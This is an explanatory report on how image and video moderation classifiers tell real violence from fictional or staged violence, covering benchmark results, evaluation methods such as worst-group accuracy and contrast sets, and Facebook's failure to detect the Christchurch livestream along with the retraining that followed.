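| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 | 77.7 | 56.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 | 73.1 | 62.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 39.8 | 18.8 | 65.5 | 53.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 19.6 | 1.6 | 52.0 | 51.5 |
| PolicyShiftGuard, 7B | 78.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 | 70.3 | 76.9 |
| People | 89.0 | 90.1 | – | – | – |

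Meta's guardrail model, Llama Guard 4, almost never changed its answer correctly when the policy changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored below random guessing. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash did much better without special training, though each still failed about half the pairs. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

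PolicyShiftGuard has the highest overall scores and takes about 0.16 seconds per picture, compared with 6 seconds for Gemini. Some of its lead comes from familiarity with the policies. On new policies, Gemini was more accurate, at 78.3% against 69.9%. One new policy, for a bank's identity checks, blocks every picture that *doesn't* show an identity document or bank card. PolicyShiftGuard was right on only 15.3% of the privacy questions that used this policy, and Gemini on 92.0%. The small model seems to have learned to adjust familiar kinds of rule better than to follow an unusual one.

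On violence, the larger version of PolicyShiftGuard does worse than GPT-5.4, Gemini and even its smaller 3-billion-parameter version when the policies are familiar. It does better on the two new violence policies, which cover journalism and gaming, where the distinction between real and fictional violence matters most. It was right 76.9% of the time on those policies, while the three general-purpose models were right between 53.8% and 62.1% of the time. Some of the general-purpose models' mistakes may come from conflicts between the policies' text and their logic.

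These percentages only loosely measure how well a model separates real from fictional violence. The category also includes self-harm, weapons and extremist symbols, and *PolicyShiftGuard* gives no paired score for violence alone. A model can also be highly accurate in this category while mostly ignoring the policies. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, another guardrail, had the best result on violence with the new policies, 79.0%, but its paired score across all subjects with those policies was 2.2.

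### Whether the "real" label is right

Every score in the table depends on the attributes being correct, and models supplied those too. Three multimodal models answered yes or no for each attribute of each picture, and the researchers used the majority answer. They report that all three models agreed on 97.5% of 475,569 decisions.

That figure is nearly worthless as evidence about violence. The decisions cover 8,973 pictures and 53 attributes, including whether a picture shows pork, a tattoo or a licence plate. Most of the attributes are absent from most pictures, and obvious absences are easy to agree on. One attribute accounts for only 1/53 of the decisions, or 1.9%, so overall agreement could have been as high as 98.1% even if the three models had split two to one on real graphic violence for every picture. A separate agreement rate for the real and fictional attributes, counted only over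 pictures with visible violence, would be much more informative.

Agreement between models also doesn't guarantee that a label is right. If three models each mistook 10% of film stills for real violence, and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong on only 2.8%. But if all three relied on the same misleading cue, such as realistic blood, they would make the same mistakes, and the majority would be wrong on the full 10% with no disagreement to flag the errors.

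Human reviewers checked some of the finished questions. Those who could see the official answer considered 95% of them reasonable, and those who couldn't see it gave the same answer 88% of the time for familiar policies and 90% for new ones. Like the three models, both groups had to judge by the visible evidence alone, so their approval shows only that a picture looks real.

The benchmark supplies no caption or title, so the only signs that a picture is a news record are inside the frame, such as a broadcaster's logo. Someone could add a logo to a picture of a real beating to get it past the social media policy. The benchmark also uses only still images, so a model can't use sound, cuts or camera movement.

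### Other policies and video

Piao and colleagues built their own benchmark, SafeEditBench, from harmful pictures. They had an AI image editor remove the harm from each picture while changing as little else as possible, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled the resulting 62 pairs of original and edited pictures under five policies, from very permissive to very strict.

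The human labels avoid mistakes that models share, but the edits remove the harm from the safe version, so they test whether a model detects harm. To test whether a model can tell real harm from fictional harm, a pair would have to keep the blood in both versions and change whether it was real.

Gemini wrote the five policies, which treat fiction very differently. According to the supplement to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, the first and most permissive policy accepts graphic violence in paintings, drawings and 3D renders. The second accepts a scene from a horror film or a game if it is clearly identifiable as fictional. The fourth accepts fictional violence that serves a story about justice or heroism, so a model would need to understand the plot. The third and fifth do not exempt fictional violence.

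Models scored poorly on this benchmark. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model, averaged 48.7 out of 100 across the five policies, and QwenGuard, a version trained for safety, averaged 32.8. Piao and colleagues' own model reached 49.4 after training on edited pictures. PolicyShiftGuard later scored 61.7, which is some evidence that training on matched policies carries over to rules in a different style.

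Piao and colleagues also showed that ordinary fine-tuning can destroy a model's ability to follow a policy. They trained a model only on the most permissive policy, under which every picture in the benchmark is safe. The model then answered "safe" to everything and scored zero on the other four policies. Training on a single platform's rules could do similar damage that tests using the same rules wouldn't reveal.

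For video, SafeWatch is a guardrail that accepts written policies and concentrates its computation on the frames relevant to them. Its developers also built a collection of 2 million videos, labelled mostly by automatic annotation. In *SAFELENS*, Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) found several wrong labels in a random sample of that collection. They then filtered the publicly available part by estimating whether learning from each video would make a model better or worse on a set of trusted videos. They kept only videos estimated to improve the model on their own category without making it worse overall. About 48,000 remained, or 2.4% of the original collection.

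The filter removes labels that conflict with the trusted set, so it can't make finer distinctions than that set does. Both use a fixed list of harm categories plus "safe". If a stabbing in a film and a real one are in the same category in the trusted set, the filter has no basis for separating them.

SafeLens, the guardrail that Nahin and colleagues trained on the result, saves computation by working in two stages. First, a small classifier estimates the probability of each category from the internal state of a multimodal model. If the highest probability is above a threshold, SafeLens answers immediately. Otherwise, the model reasons step by step, using the first-stage probabilities and a caption of each sampled frame. Nahin and colleagues report that SafeLens outperforms GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on real-world and AI-generated videos.

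This saves time on easy videos, but the first stage measures confidence about the type of harm, not whether the harm is real. A brutal film murder may be easy to classify as violence but hard to classify as acted, so SafeLens could give an instant answer about a video that needed the slower stage. A platform whose rules depend on whether harm is real could send every violent clip to the slower stage unless there is already strong evidence of where it came from.

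### Combining the designs

The labels in PolicyShiftBench came from separate attributes and a logical rule, and the policy-conditioned model learned to imitate those labels. A platform could use the attributes directly instead. Running three large models over 53 attributes would take more computation, but the platform could measure far fewer attributes, and its moderators could see why the system blocked a picture.

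A policy-conditioned model is better suited to the parts of a rule that are hard to list in advance, such as whether a narrator explains the footage or a caption mocks the victim. A platform could use the model to answer those questions one at a time, store the answers as attributes, and use code to make the final decision. The code would still need to match the text of the rule, and the gaming policy shows that this is easy to get wrong.

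Reality status needs at least three values: real, depicted and unclear. PolicyShiftBench treats an undecided attribute as absent, which never affected its labels because three models answered yes or no and couldn't tie. On a platform, the same approach would count a clip that might show a real beating as harmless under the social media policy. If clips can be marked "unclear", code can send them to a human reviewer or to a search for the original footage, and a rule about appearance can ignore the mark.

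Stored attributes also make policy changes easier. If a platform decides to allow game violence that it used to block, it can apply the new rule to the stored attributes without analysing any video again. It can't do that if the new rule depends on an attribute it didn't record. When YouTube added violence against non-combatants to the scenes that can lead to an age restriction, a system that had stored only the amount of blood and the type of injury would have had to analyse the videos again.

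## Testing whether the classifier makes the distinction

A stored label of "real" or "depicted" is useful only if the classifier that assigned it can tell the two apart, and a high accuracy score doesn't establish that. Suppose engineers test two classifiers on 1,000 violent clips. Of these, 450 show real attacks that witnesses filmed on phones, and 450 show acted attacks that crews shot with film cameras. Another 50 show real attacks shot with film cameras, for instance by news crews, and the last 50 show acted attacks that students filmed on phones. Classifier A has learned only camera style, so it labels every phone clip "real" and every film-camera clip "depicted". Classifier B makes some mistakes in all four groups.

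| Group | Clips | A is right | B is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, phone | 450 | 100% | 88% |
| Fictional, film camera | 450 | 100% | 88% |
| Real, film camera | 50 | 0% | 80% |
| Fictional, phone | 50 | 0% | 80% |
| All clips | 1,000 | 90% | 87.2% |

Classifier A has higher overall accuracy than classifier B, but it misclassifies every clip in the two small groups. If each group had 250 clips, A would score 50% and B 84%.

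### Accuracy in the worst group

The usual remedy is to report accuracy for each group and judge the classifier by the lowest figure. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, defined a group as one combination of the right answer, $y$, and a misleading feature, $a$. If $\hat{y}$ is the classifier's answer, then

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{y,\,a} P(\hat{y} = y \mid y, a)$$

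In the example, $y$ is real or fictional and $a$ is phone or film camera. A's worst-group accuracy is 0% and B's is 80%.

To see how large the gap can be, they placed photographs of birds on new backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. A standard network averaged 97.3% accuracy on test pictures, but only 60.0% on the combination of bird and background it classified worst. It had classified every training picture correctly, so the training results did not reveal the problem. When they stopped training early, average test accuracy was still 93.8%, but accuracy in the worst group was 6.7%.

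The groups can also be used in training. Sagawa and colleagues trained the network to reduce its loss on whichever group it handled worst, again stopping early. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 6.7% to 86.0%, while its average accuracy barely changed, at 93.2%.

Worst-group accuracy can reveal a confound only if someone thought to group the clips by it. If engineers group clips by camera but the classifier relies on the language people are speaking, accuracy may look fine in every group. Someone could easily have tested for the film look in Movies Fight, but only after suspecting it.

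### Defining the labels and filling the groups

A team has to define its categories before it chooses test clips. In *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), three annotators sorted 12,932 pictures into safe, unsafe and not applicable, with agreement of 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some pictures were paintings or other artistic depictions of violence. Qu and colleagues judged these by their content alone, but acknowledged that whether to do so is an open question. A classifier built for a site that allows painted violence would therefore score lower on their test for correctly allowing such pictures.

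The definitions of reality status need to settle cases such as a reenactment (depicted), a stunt that injures the performer (real) and a staged rescue that hurts the animal (real). The labels should come from records of how the clip was made, such as production credits or a court file. Annotators who label clips by how they look may make the same mistakes as the classifier, and the test will then count those mistakes as correct answers.

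Engineers then need clips for every combination of reality status and visual style:

| | Looks like phone or security footage | Looks like film or broadcast footage |
|---|---|---|
| Real harm | Witness video of a confirmed attack | News footage, an accident on a film set |
| Acted harm | Student film, rehearsal, prank | Feature film, documentary reenactment |
| Game or AI-generated harm | Game filmed off a screen, AI video in the style of a phone | Game cutscene, AI film scene |

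Witness video and feature films easily fill two of these cells, the same two that a camera-style classifier gets right. The clips also need similar amounts of blood and types of attack across the cells, or the classifier could learn that the goriest clips are usually fictional.

### Holding out whole sources

Splitting one collection at random into training and test clips leaves the same confounds in both parts. A stricter test uses clips from sources not used in training. Coşkun, Çolhak and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Smart Surveillance with Cross-Dataset Violence Detection and Decentralized Evidence Governance*, ran this test with three datasets of violent and non-violent video: SCVD, RWF-2000 and Real-Life Violence Situations. The table gives the accuracy of the network that performed best when trained on all three.

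| Trained on | Test clips from the training sources | Test clips from withheld sources |
|---|---|---|
| SCVD | 99.4% | RWF-2000: 63.6%; Real-Life Violence: 62.7% |
| SCVD and Real-Life Violence | 98.2% | RWF-2000: 66.7% |
| All three | 93.5% | None withheld |

The 93.5% figure combines uneven results. The network was right on 99.4% of the SCVD clips and 97.7% of the Real-Life Violence clips, but only 82.8% of the RWF-2000 clips. These figures measure how well it detected violence, not how well it could tell real violence from staged violence, but the same test design works for both. Engineers could train a classifier on some studios' films and some cities' phone footage, then test it on films and footage from others.

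Two collections may contain the same video, in which case the withheld source isn't entirely new. *FuseMamba-VD* (2025) reports that a search for duplicates found a Real-Life Violence test video identical to a training video in RWF-2000.

A classifier can also recognise a source before anything violent happens. Ganesh (2026), in *What Do Interaction Representations Actually Measure?*, cut each violent video off just before the violence began and kept its "violent" label. Ganesh then compared how well detectors separated these videos from normal ones before and after the cut:

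$$\text{retained} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{before}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5}$$

An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so a detector that scored 0.90 on full videos and 0.70 on the openings would retain half its advantage over chance. The actual detectors retained between 39% and 91%. One video's entire opening was a title card naming what was to come, and another had a platform's watermark in every frame, while the normal surveillance footage had neither. XD-Violence, whose makers had matched the backgrounds, did better than UCF-Crime, but detectors still retained 39–71% of their advantage on it.

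Some of that advantage may be legitimate, since a fight often begins with people approaching each other. Similarly, if a classifier can tell real violence from acted violence in the opening seconds, engineers should check whether it is using a director's voice, which is good evidence, or a distributor's logo that happens to appear only in the test's film clips.

### Changing one cue at a time

Comparing groups shows that a classifier fails on some kinds of clip, but it doesn't show which cue is responsible, because phone and film footage differ in many ways. To find out, engineers can edit one feature without changing what happened in the clip, then run it again. They might remove the music from a film scene, add film grain to a witness's video or replace "short film" in a title with "caught on camera". They should also re-save each clip without editing it, because compression alone can change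 the score.

The score may still reasonably change, since music is some evidence that a scene is acted. The odds formula gives the size of the change. If 20% of real clips and 60% of fictional ones have music, its presence multiplies the odds that a clip is real by 20/60, or one third, and its absence multiplies them by 80/40, or two. Removing the music should therefore raise the odds about sixfold, which would take a probability of 10% to 40%. The increase should be smaller if other cues already suggest a film. If the score goes from 0.10 to 0.90, the odds have risen 81-fold, and the classifier is relying on music far too heavily.

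Qu and colleagues ran a test of this kind on photographs that three older classifiers had correctly flagged as unsafe. They used an image generator to make the photographs look increasingly like oil paintings, and they also rearranged the photographs into grids. After they discarded edits that had changed the content, 17 originals and 153 variants remained. The classifiers generally made more mistakes as the painted look grew stronger or the grid finer. Because the classifiers had flagged the originals correctly, their accuracy could only fall. A stronger edit also damages more of the picture, so a comparison with equally strong edits that left the picture looking like a photograph would have helped to isolate the effect of style.

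Multimodal models have similar weaknesses. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) presents 124 types of misleading cue, collected from questions GPT-4o answered wrongly. The best of 15 models answered 37.1% of the questions correctly. Training on synthetic examples of such cues raised accuracy to 78.4%, which suggests a model can learn to resist them.

### Pairs with opposite answers

Removing the music tests whether a classifier's verdict stays the same when it should, while a contrast set tests whether it changes when it should. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts to alter existing test questions slightly, usually so that the right answer changed. One original question asked whether a sentence about two photographs was true. The sentence correctly said that two chow dogs, alike in colour and pose, were facing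 each other in one of the photographs. Changing the dogs to cats, or two to three, made it false.

The researchers measured consistency by giving a model credit only if it answered the original question and every altered version correctly. On the questions about photographs, the model's accuracy was 76.4% on the original test and 61.1% on the altered questions, and its consistency was 30.1%. The altered questions weren't simply harder, since the researchers' own scores fell by between 0.4 and 6.8 points on four other datasets where they tested themselves. Most alterations took one to three minutes, so a set of 1,000 took roughly 17 to 50 hours.

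A model that fails a contrast set doesn't make the distinction, but one that passes may still fail on changes nobody tried. Gardner and colleagues also advise against choosing changes based on which ones a particular model gets wrong, since the test would then measure that model's quirks.

Recent image tests use AI editors to make the pairs. Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025), in *SafetyPairs*, built 1,510 pairs by removing whatever made a picture unsafe. An automatic check rejected 72% of the editor's attempts, and people rejected 23% of the rest. No model exceeded 76% accuracy, although each received the full rule. The most common failure was labeling both pictures safe. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) describes both edits that remove a danger and edits that add one.

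Testing whether a classifier can tell real harm from staged harm requires pairs made from two recordings, such as a real attack and an acted copy, or from one recording shown in two different contexts. Editing an image can't produce such a pair. Removing the blood tests only whether a model detects harm, as do the edited pictures in SafeEditBench. Editing a still from a film to look like a phone picture doesn't make the harm in it real.

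*TwinPast* (2026), a test of video models, suggests a way to build the second kind. Each pair of videos ends with identical frames but begins differently, so the same question has different answers. In a moderation version, both videos could end with the same ten seconds of an acted stabbing, but only the first would show a director calling "action" beforehand. The right verdict would be "depicted" for the first video and "unclear" for the second.

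The benchmark's score separates two ways to fail. Let $D$ be the share of pairs on which a model gives two different valid answers, and $C$ the share of those pairs on which both are right. Then

$$\text{PairAcc} = D \times C$$

In one result, $D$ was 59.64% and $C$ was 29.87%, so only 17.82% of pairs were fully correct. The answers often changed with the history, but usually not to the right pair. A model that answers at random will sometimes get a pair right, but it will give the two correct answers in swapped order equally often. *TwinPast* therefore also counts swapped pairs to estimate how many correct pairs were luck. PolicyShiftBench scores pairs in a similar way, but keeps the picture fixed and changes the rule.

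### AI-generated pictures and video

AI-generated violence needs its own groups, because a classifier trained on photographs may have had no examples of it in its training data. Qu and colleagues tested this early, in 2024, using web photographs and pictures from Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated images. The table gives F1 scores for violence.

| Classifier | Training | Web photographs | AI-generated pictures |
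|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | Real photographs | 0.693 | 0.612 |
| MultiHeaded | AI-generated pictures | 0.247 | 0.533 |
| LLaVA | General-purpose | 0.413 | 0.632 |
| GPT-4V | General-purpose | 0.774 | 0.712 |

The two specialised classifiers each did better on the kind of picture they had trained on, which is a good reason to test on both kinds. The general-purpose models differed in which kind they did better on. The two collections also differ in subject and layout, so the gaps in performance don't measure the effect of AI generation alone.

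*SafeWatch* (2024) reports that GPT-4o identified 48.1% of the violence in ordinary online videos and 63.8% in AI-generated ones. The paper's own guardrail identified 68.7% and 71.2%. In 2026, Nahin and colleagues tested newer models on the generated videos. GPT-5.4 identified 84.1% of the violence, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.1% and OmniGuard-7B, a guardrail, 41.3%. Their own system, SafeLens, had the best average across all categories but identified only 65.7% of the violence. They used the ordinary videos to select training data and tune the system, so their results can't show whether generated video is harder to classify.

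A model can get all of these right without identifying which videos are generated. Detectors for generated video often fail on new sources. According to *GenVidBench* (2025), accuracy on videos from one generator fell from 85.51% to 60.15% when the training and test videos came from different sources.

*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) covers material closer to a moderator's work, with 1,830 real crisis videos and 16,056 generated ones from nine generators. None of the three families of detector worked consistently across generators. In 633 cases, all five people reviewing a generated video mistook it for real, and Gemini did little better than guessing on those videos. In a simulation of what happens to videos as people share them on social media, the detection rate for fakes by multimodal models trained for the task fell from 46.0% to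 1.4%. A detector's accuracy on original files is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on uploads, and engineers should test it on clips that have gone through the platform's own compression.

### Checking what a score means

If a platform treats a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance that harm is real, about 80% of the clips with that score should show real harm. Engineers can check this by sorting clips into bands by score and calculating the share in each band that show real harm. They need a random sample of uploads, because a test set with equal numbers of real and fictional or staged clips has a far higher share of real harm than ordinary traffic.

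A classifier's scores can match the observed frequencies even if it relies on a shortcut. Suppose classifier A scored every phone clip 0.9 and every film-camera clip 0.1. Since 450 of the 500 phone clips (90%) and 50 of the 500 film-camera clips (10%) are real, its scores would be perfectly calibrated. It would still be wrong about the 50 phone clips that aren't real and the 50 film-camera clips that are. The calibration would also fail if the mix of clips changed. For example, if a war broke out and half the film-camera uploads were news footage of real deaths, half the clips scored 0.1 would show real harm.

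### How many clips each group needs

The 50 clips in each small group of the invented test are too few for a precise estimate. If a classifier's true accuracy is $p$ and engineers want a 95% margin of error of $m$, they need about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

independent clips. For an accuracy of about 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, $n = 3.84 \times 0.16 / 0.0025 \approx 246$. With 50 clips the margin is 11 points, so B's 80% could easily be 70% or 90%. Four groups of 250 would need 1,000 clips, the same number as the original test, but engineers would have to find 200 more for each of the rare groups.

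Rare mistakes take more clips to measure. If a classifier makes no errors on 50 clips, its true error rate could still be about 6%. To show that it wrongly flags fewer than 1% of acted scenes, it would have to classify about 300 of them without a mistake. Even that rate could produce many false alarms on a large platform.

Ten excerpts from one film aren't ten independent clips, because a classifier that recognises the film will probably get them all right. Ganesh therefore counted whole videos instead of frames. The 15 violent videos from UCF-Crime were too few to detect a difference of about 0.04 in AUC between two ways of representing the picture, but the 137 from XD-Violence were enough.

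The lowest of many scores is also likely to be partly due to chance. If a classifier's true accuracy were 80% on each of 20 groups of 50 clips, the worst group would typically score around 70% by chance. Engineers should test that group again on new clips before they conclude that the classifier does worse on it.

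## Finding a real attack among games and simulations in live video

A live-video service may carry millions of harmless broadcasts for every real attack, while a test set can contain equal numbers of the two. Many of the harmless broadcasts show players shooting at one another in video games. On March 15, 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and Facebook's software didn't flag the part of the attack that he broadcast on Facebook Live.

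Guy Rosen, a vice-president at Facebook (now Meta), gave a timeline of the attack's live broadcast in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*. The broadcast lasted 17 minutes and had fewer than 200 views while it was live. The first report came 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police, by which time it had about 4,000 views.

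Facebook prioritized reports about broadcasts still under way because it might be able to send help. It prioritized reports about recently ended broadcasts only if the reason given was suicide. The first report on the Christchurch video came after the broadcast had ended and gave a different reason, so it didn't qualify.

### Why the software missed it

Rosen named two causes. Facebook needed many thousands of examples to train a detector, and it had too few because such attacks are rare. It also had to avoid flagging harmless video that looked similar. If the software flagged thousands of live-streamed video games, Rosen argued, reviewers could miss a real attack among them and lose the chance to alert the emergency services.

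The Christchurch gunman wore a camera on his helmet. Neil Potts, Facebook's public policy director, told British lawmakers that terrorist footage from this viewpoint "was a type of video we had not seen before", according to Fortune's *Facebook Executive Testifies on AI Failure to Detect the Christchurch Mosque Shooting* (2019). First-person shooter games use the same viewpoint, so a detector trained on plenty of game footage and hardly any real footage of this kind could learn to treat the viewpoint itself as a sign that a video is harmless.

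Facebook reviewed the failure in an internal document dated June 27, 2019, which former employee Frances Haugen later leaked. The broadcast had scored relatively low on the graphic violence classifier, according to Gizmodo's *How the 2019 Christchurch Massacre Changed Facebook Forever*. The Guardian reported the score as 0.11, against a threshold of 0.65.

Lowering the threshold would have been a poor fix. To catch a video that scored 0.11, Facebook would have had to flag every other broadcast that scored at least that high, probably including a great many game streams.

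### Retraining with staged attacks

Facebook needed more footage of shootings from the gunman's viewpoint, but there was hardly any from real attacks. According to Gizmodo, the company collected police body-camera footage, military videos, and recordings of "recreational shootings and simulations". It used shooter games as examples of what not to block.

The technology news site DIGIT reported that, from October 2019, London's Metropolitan Police would contribute recordings of its firearms officers in training. Facebook provided the body cameras. The officers practised responding to terrorist attacks, hostage-taking and other scenarios on land, on water and on public transport, according to Police Professional's *MPS firearms officers begin filming training for counter-terror initiative*. Facebook said it wanted to detect real first-person violence without wrongly flagging "fictional content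 from movies or video games".

A police exercise is staged, and normally nobody gets hurt. Using one as a substitute for an attack was a reasonable compromise if the detector only had to distinguish camera footage from game graphics. But a detector can't learn from such footage to tell a real shooting from a rehearsed one. It may well flag police exercises, paintball matches and film shoots, and a platform can tolerate these false alarms only if reviewers have time to dismiss them.

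The Guardian reported that Facebook's retrained system gave the Christchurch video a score of 0.96. Gizmodo reported that detection time for a violent broadcast fell from five minutes to about 12 seconds. The 0.96 score is weak evidence that the system would detect the next attack, because Facebook measured it on the video that had prompted the retraining. Its engineers had chosen the new training data to resemble that video, and the next attacker might film at night, indoors or with a phone.

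The new score is also hard to interpret without the scores of harmless videos. If retraining had pushed every video of someone aiming a gun above 0.65, the Christchurch video could have reached 0.96 without the detector getting any better at telling it from a game.

A fairer test would use attacks that happened after engineers finished the detector, but these are so rare that it would take years to learn much. Even if the detector caught the next five, it could still miss nearly half of all attacks, because a detector that catches only 55% of them would catch five in a row about one time in 20 ($0.55^5 \approx 0.05$).

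### One attack among five million broadcasts

Facebook had "millions" of live broadcasts a day in 2019, according to Rosen. Suppose that there are 5 million on a particular day and one of them shows an attack. The detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless broadcasts. The number of false alarms is

$$4{,}999{,}999 \times 0.001 \approx 5{,}000$$

If the detector catches the attack, about one alert in 5,000 is real. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly change that proportion, because there is only one attack to find. To leave ten false alerts a day, the false-alarm rate would have to be

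$$\frac{10}{5{,}000{,}000} = 0.0002\%$$

This is one harmless broadcast in 500,000, a rate 500 times lower than before. The table shows the effect of different rates, assuming that the detector catches the attack and a reviewer spends one minute on each alert.

| Harmless broadcasts flagged | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Reviewing time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 833 hours |
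| 0.1% | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 83 hours |
| 0.01% | 500 | 1 in 500 | 8 hours |
| 0.0002% | 10 | 1 in 11 | 10 minutes |

At 0.1%, the reviewing would take about ten people working eight-hour shifts. Facebook had about 15,000 content reviewers in 2019, so it had enough people for that. It would be harder to ensure that they worked quickly and stayed attentive. An alert would arrive every 17 seconds on average, and reviewers would have to judge each one while the broadcast was still live. Most days would have no attack. If there were one a month, reviewers would dismiss about 150,000 false alarms for every real one, so Rosen had good reason to worry that they would miss it.

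The average rate also doesn't show where the false alarms come from. Suppose 250,000 of the broadcasts are shooter games, and the detector flags 1.8% of them but only 0.01% of the rest. Games then cause 4,500 of the 4,975 false alarms. If training on more games cuts their rate to 0.1%, the total falls to 725. About two-thirds of those come from other broadcasts, such as paintball, hunting and news, and training on more game footage won't remove them.

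The target is even stricter because the detector has to keep checking each broadcast. If it scores a half-hour broadcast every 10 seconds, it has 180 chances to raise a false alert. Five million such broadcasts a day would produce 900 million scores, so a limit of ten false alerts a day would allow only one per 90 million scores.

Engineers can require several high scores in a row before the system raises an alarm. This prevents false alarms from brief triggers, such as a film playing on a television in the background. It helps less with a shooter game, which may resemble an attack for the whole match. Each extra score required also delays the alarm by another 10 seconds.

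Alternatively, a slower model could check each alert before a person does. It would have to dismiss 99.8% of the 5,000 false alarms to leave ten. If it also kept 95% of the real attacks that reached it, the two models together would catch about 90% of attacks. But the second model's false alarms would be the harmless broadcasts that look most like attacks, so it would need evidence that the first model hadn't used, such as speech, a game's on-screen score or the account's history.

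Engineers can at least measure the false-alarm rate, because a platform has an almost unlimited supply of harmless broadcasts. To show that the rate is below 0.0002%, they would have to run the detector on about 1.5 million of these broadcasts without a false alarm. Published test sets are far too small. If a detector raised no false alarms on the 300 normal clips that Mokhtari and colleagues used, its true rate could still be nearly 1%, or almost 50,000 false alerts a day.

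### Attacks after Christchurch

Facebook's software continued to miss shootings. Gizmodo lists the killing of David Dorn, a retired police chief, shown on Facebook Live in 2020, and a man's live broadcast of his girlfriend's shooting a few months later. Much of the new training footage was filmed from behind a gun, so it would have helped less with shootings filmed from other angles.

Other documents that Haugen leaked describe stranger mistakes. Facebook's software labelled attackers' live broadcasts of mass shootings as paintball games or a trip through a car wash, according to Ars Technica's *Facebook AI moderator confused videos of mass shootings and car washes* (2021). It also labelled cockfights as car crashes, which puzzled the company's researchers for weeks, according to Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*.

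Rosen had worried about software that mistakes games for attacks. Mistaking an attack for paintball is more dangerous, because the software then would not send the broadcast to a reviewer. Neither article gives the dates of the broadcasts, so some of these mistakes may have happened before the retraining.

Facebook employees estimated in March 2021 that automated removals accounted for only 0.6% of the views of content that broke the company's policy on violence and incitement. To make such estimates, Facebook ran its software on a sample of posts and had people check the results. The figure is a poor measure of how well the software detected attack videos, because the policy mainly covers threats and calls for violence. It also leaves out posts that Facebook showed to fewer people instead of removing. The software's tendency to miss violations was partly a choice. According to Ars Technica,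 insiders said that Facebook's leaders worried more about removing too much, so engineers tended to train models that avoided false positives.

Other attackers used Twitch, a service best known for video game broadcasts. In October 2019, a gunman killed two people in Halle, Germany, and streamed the attack on Twitch. About five people watched live, but the recording had 2,200 views in the half-hour before Twitch removed it, according to Video Game Law, a website at the University of British Columbia.

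Twitch acted much faster on May 14, 2022, when a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. He had been broadcasting for more than 20 minutes when the shooting began, and Twitch ended the broadcast less than two minutes later, according to Ofcom's *The Buffalo Attack* (2022). At most 28 people watched any of it. A detector's speed on such a broadcast is meaningful only if engineers measure it from the first violence, not from the start of the broadcast.

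Twitch hasn't made clear whether software or a person first detected the Buffalo attack. It credits automatic detection, round-the-clock staff, user reports and channel moderators. Its spokespeople were reluctant to give exact details that might help future attackers, according to motoring.co.za's *How Twitch took down Buffalo shooter's stream in under 2 minutes*. The quick removal is good evidence that the whole system worked, but it doesn't show that a classifier distinguished a real shooting from the games around it.

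Ofcom suggests that user reports may matter more for live video than for other posts, because automated tools are less likely to monitor it continuously. After the Christchurch attack, Facebook made it possible to report violence or terrorism in a live broadcast with one click. But reports depend on who is watching, and a small audience chosen by an attacker may include nobody willing to report him. The Buffalo gunman sent people the link himself shortly before his attack.

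Some people proposed delaying live video, as some television stations do. Rosen objected that a delay would not help because there were too many broadcasts, and that it would slow down reports from viewers. His first objection is weaker if software can check the broadcasts instead of people. A detector that recognised a shooting in 12 seconds could stop a broadcast with a 30-second delay before any viewer saw the violence. But it would have to act without waiting for a reviewer, and at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% it would cut off 5,000 harmless broadcasts a day.

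Platforms can also limit who may broadcast, which requires no judgement about the footage. Facebook began suspending people from Live for 30 days after a single serious violation. In 2022 YouTube required people to have at least 50 subscribers to stream from a phone. These limits can't stop an attacker who has never broken Facebook's rules or who already has enough subscribers on YouTube.

### Matching copies of a known attack

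Once a person has confirmed that a video shows a real attack, software only has to recognise the copies. Facebook removed the original Christchurch broadcast and stored its hash, according to its *Update on New Zealand* (2019). This kind of hash is a fingerprint, unlike the hash in a provenance record, so an upload still matches if its hash differs slightly from the stored one. Allowing larger differences catches more altered copies but also matches more unrelated videos.

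In the first 24 hours, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies. It blocked 1.2 million of them before anyone could see them and removed the other 300,000 after people had posted them. These figures don't measure how many copies it missed.

The copies that got through were often heavily altered. Rosen counted more than 800 visually distinct versions. Some people edited the video to defeat the matching, while others filmed a television or recorded their own screen. Facebook responded by also matching the sound, which could identify a copy if the picture had changed but the soundtrack hadn't.

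A platform can't match a video until it has a copy, so matching could not detect the original Christchurch broadcast. Companies had more success against the Islamic State, partly because they had infiltrated the group's channels on Telegram, a messaging service. They could obtain a propaganda video there and block it before anyone tried to upload it. Good Morning America reported that Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, saw "no equivalent chokepoint" for the Christchurch video.

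Platforms extend the protection by sharing hashes. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry organisation, activated its emergency procedure about two hours after the Buffalo attack. Over the next 25.5 hours, its members added hashes for about 740 images and 130 videos to a common database. A platform that had never received the footage could then recognise it when someone uploaded it.

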